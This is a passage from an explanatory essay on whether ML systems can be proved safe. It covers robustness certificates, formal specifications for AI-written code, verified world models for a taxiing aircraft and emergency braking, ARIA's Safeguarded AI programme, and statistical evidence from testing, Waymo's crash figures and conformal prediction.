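Images with very different pixel values can have the same meaning. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 levels takes it outside the ball, and moving the camera slightly can turn a dark pixel on the edge of a coat into a bright one. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers real camera movements, but these movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The orange vehicle that hid the traffic cones differs from a grey one by far more than 8/255, so certified robustness around a photograph with a grey vehicle would not have ruled out the crash.

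Robustness also does not depend on whether the original answer was right, so a network that classifies every image as an empty road is perfectly robust even though it is wrong about every image that shows something else.

Local robustness is still worth proving for some systems, because ordinary testing tends to miss adversarial examples, which are real failures. Girard-Satabin and colleagues regard them as a security risk, since people cannot see the changes and several networks often misclassify the same altered image. An attacker may therefore not need access to the network in the car. A proof rules out every attack within the ball, including those nobody has invented yet. The programs that produce these proofs can also check other properties. For example, the competition includes a network that estimates how long an aircraft component will last, and engineers have written requirements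 for how certain changes in the sensor readings should affect that estimate.

How useful the certificates are depends on the attacker. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers have reason to limit themselves to invisible changes. Someone who wants to fool a car can put a sticker on a road sign. For a pedestrian detector, the current loss of accuracy on ordinary images would probably cause more accidents than the certificates would prevent.

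### Honest and harmless text

Text has a more severe form of the same problem. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by one word, while two versions of the same advice may share no words.

The 2026 competition includes safeNLP, a set of problems about language. One of its two networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with requests for medical advice. For each example sentence, the designers produced variants with spelling changes, different words or a new phrasing, some written by a language model. A separate network turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then found the smallest box containing these lists and asked verifiers to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

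The proof is exact, but it covers only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the network that turns sentences into numbers. A new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box, and the box may also contain sentences that mean something else. Whether the variants preserve the meaning is a matter of judgement.

People mostly want a chatbot's answers to be honest and harmless, but neither property has an accepted formal definition. Even a simple definition of honesty, such as never asserting what the system believes to be false, would require defining what a passage of text asserts and what a network believes. It would also miss true statements that mislead. If a buyer asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident, "It has passed every inspection" may be both true and deceptive.

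Whether an answer is harmful depends on what happens after someone reads it. A nurse may need a list of fatal drug doses to avoid a mistake, and a poisoner could use the same list to kill. No rule based only on the text can classify both cases correctly. A full definition of harm would have to include the reader's intentions and the consequences of the answer, which requires a model of the world outside the conversation.

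Developers therefore describe the behaviour they want in ordinary prose. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, are long documents that people or other language models have to interpret.

Some narrower requirements are easy to formalise. A developer can add a filter that blocks any answer containing a phrase from a fixed list, and prove in a few lines that no such phrase reaches the user, however large the model is. But a filter for the word "kill" would block instructions for killing a frozen computer process and let through a description of a murder that avoids the word.

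### Checking code and mathematics one output at a time

For code and mathematics, people can often check each output without proving anything about the model that produced it. When a language model writes a mathematical proof in Lean, Lean rejects it if any step fails. Nobody has to understand the model, which may have billions of parameters, to rely on an accepted proof. The check prevents wrong proofs from passing but does not guarantee that the model will find a correct one.

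The same kind of check is possible for code if someone states what the program should do. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that writing this statement is now the bottleneck, because language models write code faster than people can review it. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A programmer can specify either reading exactly, and a verifier can then prove that a program meets the specification, but the proof can't determine which reading the user wanted.

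A specification can also be too weak without anyone noticing. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but it didn't require every common element to appear in the result, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

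An automated check found this error by using test cases with known answers to measure how sound and complete the specification is. A sound specification accepts right answers, and a complete one rejects wrong ones. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3]. The check replaces this with wrong answers, such as [2] or an empty list, and counts how many the specification rejects. GPT-4's version accepts both. The method depends on good test cases, though, and someone has to know the right answers. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is correct.

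The user can settle the matter without reading any logic. A system called TiCoder generates several programs from the same request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but it shows why code is easier to specify than photographs. Each possible meaning of "remove duplicates" is exact, and one well-chosen example can separate two of them. Asking people about individual photographs never produces a complete definition of "pedestrian", because there is no short list of exact meanings to choose from.

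Specification works best where people invented the domain. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which language models translate the English standards for internet data formats into a formal language. Another program then turns each formal description into code that provably conforms to it. The system has produced code for reading 20 standard formats. Engineers designed these formats to be exact, so the English standards already contained nearly everything the formal versions needed.

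Most of the results Lahiri surveys concern short, self-contained functions, and he lists larger software among the open problems. He also asks what a specification would mean for a program that includes machine learning. A verifier could prove that a car's braking code responds correctly whenever the function pedestrian_ahead returns "true". But specifying that function would require the definition that Salay and Czarnecki could not complete.

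## Proving safety against a model of the environment

A safety proof for a car that relies on a camera needs an environment model E that covers the images the camera may deliver. The second premise of the argument against provable safety is that nobody can write such a model. Researchers have tested this premise on a simpler case, an aircraft taxiing down an empty runway.

### A runway drawn by a neural network

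The aircraft is a Cessna rolling at 5 metres per second. A camera on its wing photographs the runway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each image, and a short formula turns the estimate into a steering angle. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance p from the centre line and the angle θ between its heading and the runway. In a time step Δt, at speed v, with steering angle φ and a distance L between the front and back wheels, the state changes as follows:

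p ← p + v · Δt · sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ

The steering formula is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p and θ are the network's estimates. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 metres off the centre line and heading straight, the aircraft steers 3.7 degrees back towards the line. This part of E is easy to write, but the step from the aircraft's state to the camera's image is hard.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) filled this gap with a second neural network. They took 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway from a flight simulator and shrank each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. The generator takes four numbers as input. Two give the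 aircraft's state, and the other two cover whatever else varies in the images, such as how much of a painted dash is in view. Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with these four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough to verify.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, and the equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft could enter next. A cell is safe if no chain of these steps leads off the runway. The aircraft provably stayed on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading was reasonably straight. If it started within 10 degrees of straight, it settled near the centre line within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards.

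The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but no others. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this, and they measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make. In the worst match for the generator they used, the angle of the runway's edge was slightly off. Another generator, trained differently, had not learned to draw large parts of the centre line. A proof based on that one would have been equally valid but much less useful.

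They also had to set the limits of E. The two extra numbers originally ranged from −1 to 1, but the extremes produced images with odd artefacts, so they cut the range to ±0.8. They left other weather and other times of day to future work, and their equations of motion don't include wind or skidding tyres.

### Error rates instead of images

Boeing's TaxiNet is a larger network for the same task that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed it without modelling the images. They sorted the aircraft's true position into five classes and its heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it reported each class. The table gives the results for heading.

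| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages, with a similar table for position, replace both the camera and the network. A program called PRISM combines them with simple models of the steering and the aircraft's motion, and calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this takes less than a tenth of a second. The size of TaxiNet doesn't affect the calculation, because the analysis uses only its error rates. Some of those rates are high. When the aircraft was near the right-hand edge, TaxiNet placed it on the centre line in 24% of images.

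The calculation assumes that the 11,108 images are independent samples of what the aircraft will encounter, that their distribution never changes, and that the errors at different steps are independent. On these figures, TaxiNet would misread a straight heading ten times in a row about once in 76,000 attempts. But if low sun causes the first mistake, the sun will still be low in the next image, and ten mistakes in a row may be almost as common as one.

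An entry of zero also doesn't show that an error is impossible. TaxiNet never output "left" in the 629 images where the aircraft was near the right-hand edge, but a true error rate of up to about 0.5% could produce no errors in 629 tries. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for sampling error, but only for four steps, because longer runs exceeded their two-hour limit. They also left out any error that had not occurred in the data.

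*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) counts TaxiNet's errors separately for bright and dark scenes. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and 44 as showing the aircraft turned to one side. For dark images, it classified 499 correctly and 621 as turned to the same side. A single table for all conditions would hide this difference, and a probability calculated from that table would apply only to an airport with the same mixture of light and dark as the test images.

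### Better stand-ins for the camera

As in bound propagation, a proof can fail even when the system is safe, because the verifier works with an over-approximation, a set of states larger than the one the vehicle can reach. The excess grows with every step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces it by analysing several steps together. In one test with coarse cells, analysing each step separately could not prove the taxiing aircraft safe at 3 seconds, but analysing two steps at a time could, with the same aircraft and network.

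Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combined measured errors with a proof in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They used test runs to find a limit that the error in a neural network's estimates stays within with a chosen probability, then calculated every state a vehicle could reach if the limit holds. They set different limits for different states because, for example, a camera image may blur at high speed. This gave much tighter results for a simulated car on a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car. The method needs an exact model of how the vehicle moves and test runs that resemble its future use.

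*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) returns to emergency braking, in which a simulated car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The network that stands in for the camera takes the car's state and a few extra numbers, each representing a physical condition such as the lighting. A proof that holds for a range of these numbers therefore covers a known range of conditions, which was not true of the two extra numbers in Katz's generator. The new network also reproduced unseen simulator images better than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

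They divided the car's starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found a crash in 3,498, though in some of those it may have been impossible for any driver to stop in time. The other 1,825 were undecided after 550 hours of computing on a powerful graphics processor, nearly all because the team had not yet analysed them. They decided every cell in an older greyscale version of the problem, where the best previous method had left 38% undecided.

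A more accurate network can be harder to verify. The proofs for colour images used a fairly small network to judge distance, with an average error of 0.38 metres. A larger network reduced the error to 0.17 metres, but in about ten hours of computing the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the small one. An engineer who needs a proof therefore has a reason to choose the less accurate network.

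Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the extra numbers, so that each state produces exactly one image. They trained their stand-in to make the controller act as it would on the real image, and gave less weight to parts of the picture that the controller ignores. Their bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But one image per state cannot represent changes in light or weather, as Akinwande and colleagues point out, so the bounds are narrower partly because they cover fewer conditions.

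People can therefore write a usable E for a camera, at least on a runway or in a simple braking test, but nobody has proved that a real camera's images stay within it. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images. Whether the model is good enough remains an empirical question.

### Guaranteed safe AI

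*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, proposes extending this method to powerful AI systems in general. Each system would come with a world model that describes how its actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

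Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. The table lists their levels with an example of each.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, apart from whatever the AI system has learned implicitly | An ordinary chatbot |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | The runway generator |
| 2 | A learned system that produces causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models written by scientists | A program that proposes explanations for an epidemic, including the published ones |
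| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited | A checked model of how stock moves through a supply chain |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physics | None for a street or a human body |
| 5 | No particular model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | A filter that provably never passes on a listed phrase |

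The work on taxiing and braking uses a level 1 model for the camera and simple, readable equations for the motion. So part of the proposal is to replace black boxes with models that people can check.

A world model may only need to set limits on what can happen, though critics often assume it has to predict what will happen. The proof then holds as long as reality stays within those limits. Civil engineers routinely design a bridge for the heaviest load it could reasonably have to carry, without predicting its traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to express this kind of uncertainty, where nobody can give a probability, as well as ordinary probabilities. A proof about braking could then assume only that the car in front cannot slow down faster than its tyres allow, without modelling its driver.

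A safety proof can use limits on what the environment might do instead of an exact model of it. The limits have to include everything that can really happen and be tight enough for the system to be useful.

### When a safe bound is too loose

Seshia and colleagues had warned that a model in which surrounding vehicles can make any manoeuvre will always allow a crash. Seshia also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, so its supporters know about this problem. How serious the problem is depends on what the surroundings can do.

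The car in the emergency-braking example needs 35 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, including the 10 metres it covers in the half-second before it brakes. If the car in front is going at the same speed and cannot brake any harder, a gap of 10 metres is always enough. If the car in front might stop dead, the gap has to be 35 metres. Neither assumption involves the other driver's intentions, and the car can still drive normally on an open road under either one.

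Now suppose a pedestrian is standing 2 metres from the car's path and can run at 3 metres per second. They could be in front of the car in two-thirds of a second. After its half-second reaction time, the car has only a sixth of a second left to brake, so it can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 1.3 metres per second or less. To guarantee that it never hits anyone who might run into the road, the car would have to pass every person on the pavement at walking pace.

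A proof that assumes pedestrians never run into the road without warning does not cover the few who do. An engineer could instead accept a small probability of a collision, as the guaranteed safe AI proposal allows, but someone then has to estimate how often people run into the road. That estimate has to come from observation and may be wrong in another city or near a school, so the guarantee is no more reliable than the estimate.

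Cameras are harder to model. Human bodies limit how fast people can run, but there is no comparable limit on which images may appear when a person is in the road. The only set certain to include all the real images is the set of all possible images. That set includes pictures of an empty road, so a safety proof would have to cover the case where the camera shows an empty road while someone is standing in front of the car. No car that relies on its camera could be proved safe in that case. Using a smaller set requires deciding which images to leave out, and so far researchers have done this by learning from examples.

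Loose bounds work best where some action is safe whatever the surroundings do. A device driver can reject a malformed message, and many industrial machines can shut down. Loose bounds work badly where a system depends on people behaving sensibly, as a car in city traffic does.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis machines

The best-known dispute about these ideas concerns a proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe. Andrew Dickson, whose LessWrong essay Omohundro disputed, argued in more detail than Hatfield-Dodds that nobody could write such a proof.

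Dickson compares the proposal with what formal verification achieves now. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered errors in the program, but not the physical process of landing or a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

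The human body is far harder to model than a landing on Mars. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of a very simple bacterial cell, which covered 20 minutes of the cell's life and tracked chemical reactions rather than every atom. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated, and harm may take years to appear. A simulation would also need to start from detailed measurements of a particular body, and nobody can make such measurements.

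Both critics also argue that a proof shifts the work to validating the model. If somebody did write a program to predict the effects of any DNA sequence on a person, people would have to test its predictions by experiment, as they do for a new drug, before relying on proofs based on it. Dickson adds that a buyer would need a thorough physical inspection to establish that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

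Defenders of the proposal replied that its critics had attacked an exaggerated version. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a much narrower property than being unable to make anything harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise write about keeping the risk below a conservative limit, not about simulating a whole body. Dickson's calculation does not count against these versions.

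The narrower property is realistic because the proof requires no biology. A DNA sequence is a string of letters, and a programmer can prove that a machine's software rejects every string that matches a fixed list under a stated rule. Specialists still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the proof provides no assurance about anything they leave off. Such a machine could be very useful, but building one would not show that anyone can prove a sequence safe for humans.

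The known physics that Omohundro appeals to can give firm limits for some questions without any simulation. For example, a 2-kilogram drone with 100,000 joules in its battery cannot climb more than about 5,100 metres in still air, whatever its software does, because energy is conserved. But a conservation law gives no useful limit on the harm from a virus, because a virus multiplies using the energy and materials of its host. A useful limit would require deriving a simpler model of infection from the physics and proving how far it can be wrong. Nobody has such a model, which would be at level 4.

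### What ARIA did with £59 million

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research, adopted guaranteed safe AI as a programme. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan had three strands: building tools for writing models and proofs, training specialised AI systems to use those tools, and developing applications that combine software with physical processes, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that had verified its actions.

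In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main part of the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had been improving faster than he expected for a year, and he thought they would soon have most of the abilities he had planned to fund. He had already concluded that he would probably not fund any of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

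ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which sets out the new plan, dates from May 2026. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

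ARIA chose cybersecurity mostly because of urgency. AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, and results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. There was also a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA had also given up some of its earlier hopes. It now thinks it was wrong to expect that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and Ammann adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

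None of these reasons is that modelling the physical world proved impossible. ARIA cancelled the funding round that would have tested such modelling on a larger scale, so the change of course is not evidence either way about whether the original plan would have worked. The first round of physical projects continues. In one of them, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it operates.

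Still, the programme moved to a field where E is unusually easy to write. A firewall's environment is the data that arrives from the network. A verifier can allow an attacker to send any sequence of bits, because a correct firewall has a safe response to each one. This is the loosest possible bound, and it would be useless for a camera. ARIA did not give this as its reason for the move, but it may help to explain why proofs about software arrive sooner.

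The new plan still includes physical systems as a later goal, along with scientific models of climate, epidemics, the economy and similar subjects. Ammann suggests that these models "may require" verifying consistency instead of correctness. ARIA has not announced that it will do this. A proof of consistency might show that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict one another, but the model could still predict the wrong number of infections. The suggestion is reasonable for fields where the causes are uncertain, and it implies that a proof of correctness may be out of reach there.

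### Learned models with a measured error

If nobody can write a world model by hand, a machine might learn one and also measure its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda based on this idea. An agent would learn a simplified model of its environment while it learns to act. A verifier would use that model to check whether the agent meets its specification, and would report the result along with how closely the model matches the real environment. The agent would not need the equations of its environment in advance, as long as it could try actions there or in a simulator. Delgrange cites earlier work in which researchers learned models with a measurable error, but the full system does not exist yet.

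A short calculation shows how small the error has to be. Suppose that in every situation, the model's probabilities for what happens next are within ε of the true ones. Over T steps, the model's probability of an accident can then be wrong by at most

T · ε

A car that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 in an hour. To keep the total error below 1%, ε has to be less than about 0.00000014. Ruling out an unmodelled event with that probability would take about 20 million trials without seeing it, and the bound requires this in every situation, not just on average. The true error may be much smaller than T · ε, but proving that would require further knowledge of the environment.

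An agent also collects most of its data in the places it visits most. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklift trucks drive there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has more data. He notes that current ways of estimating the model's error often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. Marking a route as uncertified is a sensible precaution in places the robot has not seen, but it gives less protection against changes in a corridor the robot knows well.

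Engineers have had simplified models with proven error bounds for decades. Ghosh, an independent researcher, argues in the position paper *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) that people who build learned world models have overlooked them. A full simulation of air moving through a building can take hours, so engineers reduce it to a few dominant patterns that a computer can update in real time. In the early 2010s, researchers controlled the cooling of a data centre with such a model, using patterns learned from about 100 temperature sensors. An error bound indicated when the controller could rely on a prediction. Ghosh proposes a similar test for any model that controls a critical system, under which the model must, for each action, either predict the result within a certified tolerance or report that it cannot.

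Ghosh admits that the older models had serious limits. Engineers had to calibrate them separately for each building, and the error bounds covered only seconds. But unlike many learned models, they could be checked against known equations. Engineers can put a simplified prediction of heat or airflow back into those equations and measure how badly it fits. No known equation for street scenes allows the same check. Ghosh's approach therefore looks most promising for power stations, chemical plants and other places where a formal model already exists but is too slow to use.

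### Models written by AI and checked by people

Language models now write code well, and a formal model is a kind of code. Delgrange suggests that when an agent meets something new, a language model could write a small program that describes the situation in the language of PRISM, the tool that Păsăreanu and colleagues used for TaxiNet. A verifier would check this program against the specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would then revise the program. If a corridor in the warehouse is blocked, for example, the language model would write a new description without it, and the robot would use that description to plan a new route.

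The verifier can find a contradiction in such a program, or a route that leads to a collision, but it cannot detect that the language model left out an object such as a forklift. To address this, Delgrange proposes letting the robot try the plan, collect new observations and repeat the process. This will correct many mistakes, but the robot may not discover the forklift until it encounters it.

ARIA's plan gives this job to people. Large numbers of AI agents would write models, specifications and proofs, and a small trusted program would check the proofs. Ammann expects that people would then mainly need to examine the specifications and assumptions, since errors there would carry through every later step. ARIA is funding tools to help them find unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme's models would be at level 3 of Dalrymple's scale if experts audited them fully.

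AI greatly reduces the work of writing such models, which weakens one practical objection to guaranteed safe AI, that nobody has the time to formalise a large system. It helps less with deciding whether a model is true. A pharmacist can check an AI-written rule about how long a vaccine keeps at 8 degrees against published measurements, and can ask colleagues whether the model has left out a step in the supply chain. Auditors would have no such measurements for a formula meant to cover every image a camera may deliver when a person is in the road, and could only compare the formula with more photographs.

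## What can be guaranteed from data and system design

If auditors can check a formula only by comparing it with more photographs, they could use those photographs to test the car directly. A test needs no environment model E, because the real environment supplies the inputs, and it needs only enough of a specification to recognise a failure. Anyone can tell that a car has hit someone without defining "pedestrian" in pixels. But tests cover only the situations that occurred in them, so their value depends on how rare failures have to be.

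### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

When pn is 3, this is about 0.05. A system with a failure rate above 3/n therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that

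p ≤ 3/n

This is the PAC calculation for a single hypothesis. After training there is only one network to check, so the number of photographs needed doesn't depend on the network's size. 300 fresh photographs without a mistake are enough to bound its error at 1%, compared with the trillion examples that the PAC formula gave for a billion parameters. The error rate can still be estimated well if the network makes some mistakes. If it is wrong about 500 photographs out of 10,000, its true error rate is probably within half a percentage point of 5%.

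The rule is much less helpful for very rare failures. Aviation authorities expect an airliner's flight controls to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. All the world's airliners together fly fewer than 100 million hours a year, so they would need more than 30 years, and nobody could change the software in that time.

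Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written versions of a program and letting them vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But showing that the failures are independent to that degree would take as much testing as before. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had run 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Neural networks probably have the same problem, since different networks often misclassify the same altered image.

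Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a long run without failures should lead an engineer to expect. Suppose the engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ, so that all values are equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t·e^(−λt). The probability of surviving another t hours is then

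∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

A system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year. An engineer could start with a more favourable opinion of the system, based on good development practice or experience with similar programs, but Littlewood and Strigini found no such evidence strong enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

Both papers were about conventional software. A learned system is no harder to test, but engineers can also review the code of conventional flight software and prove parts of it correct. For a pedestrian detector, testing has to provide much more of the evidence.

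### How many miles are enough

Road traffic sets a far lower standard than aviation. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has been between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, dividing 3 by the rate to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would require it to drive further. Estimating a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

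The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 95% | 55 |
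| Anyone injured | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93% | 87 |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 86% | 56 |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 82% | 36 |

These figures depend on the human benchmark. Waymo built it from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the number of human injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries does not include this correction.

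The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it shows that Waymo's cars are safer than current traffic but not that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver. A benchmark for sober drivers would require their mileage, which nobody records. In a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so old cars do not explain the result.

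The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. From the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, IIHS kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. No other company publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS also considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a much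 larger number of driverless cars.

The record applies to the conditions in which Waymo drives. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing crashes per mile isn't valid if the places and conditions differ. Waymo's cities have little snow, and the benchmark isn't adjusted for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

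Waymo's cars also have not driven far enough to show whether they prevent deaths. At the national rate, 271 million miles would lead to about three or four deaths. The *Los Angeles Times* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of them apparently its fault. One of these, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the 271 million miles, which leaves two. If those are the only two, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over that distance is about 0.2 to 7, which includes rates both far better and far worse than the national average. That average is a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. It had enough data for a significant result on serious injuries because human drivers cause them much more often than deaths.

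Waymo's figures also combine all versions of its software. Strictly, the rule of three applies only to a system that doesn't change, and an update could introduce a new fault in every car at once. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists Waymo recalls after cars drove into flooded streets and construction zones. Such failures can occur even when the average crash rate is excellent. Waymo therefore uses simulations and other tests, rather than its crash record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

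Even so, there is strong evidence that a system that relies heavily on learned components has injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same cities. This comparison did not require a formal model of a street. The crash rate measures the whole service, including its maps, sensors and the staff who advise the cars remotely, so it does not give an error rate for any one neural network.

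### Conformal prediction

A crash rate does not indicate how far to trust a particular output. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, attaches a margin of error to each output of any trained network, without a model of the domain.

An engineer has a network that estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image. The engineer collects 99 new images with known true distances and records the size of the network's error on each, called the calibration score. The engineer then takes the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.6 metres, the network reports its next estimate as a range, for example 30 metres plus or minus 0.6. The range will contain the true distance with at least 90% probability.

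The proof only involves counting. Add the error on the next image to the 99 calibration scores, which makes 100 scores. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It falls within the 0.6-metre margin if its rank is 90 or lower, and the probability of that is 90/100. In general, with n calibration scores and a permitted error rate α, the engineer takes the score with rank

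k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Independent samples from one distribution are always exchangeable, so the assumption is slightly weaker than the one behind PAC learning. The network can be as large and as badly trained as anyone likes. A bad network simply gets a wide margin.

The method can also produce sets of labels. A network might output "pedestrian or cyclist" when it cannot safely choose between them, and the car can then prepare for both.

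Conformal prediction has the same difficulty with rare failures. With 99 scores, the smallest error rate it can guarantee is 1%, because a lower rate would require a score ranked above the largest one. Guaranteeing one error in a billion would take almost a billion calibration images. The 90% figure is an average over possible calibration sets, so with 99 images the actual coverage could easily be 86% or 94%.

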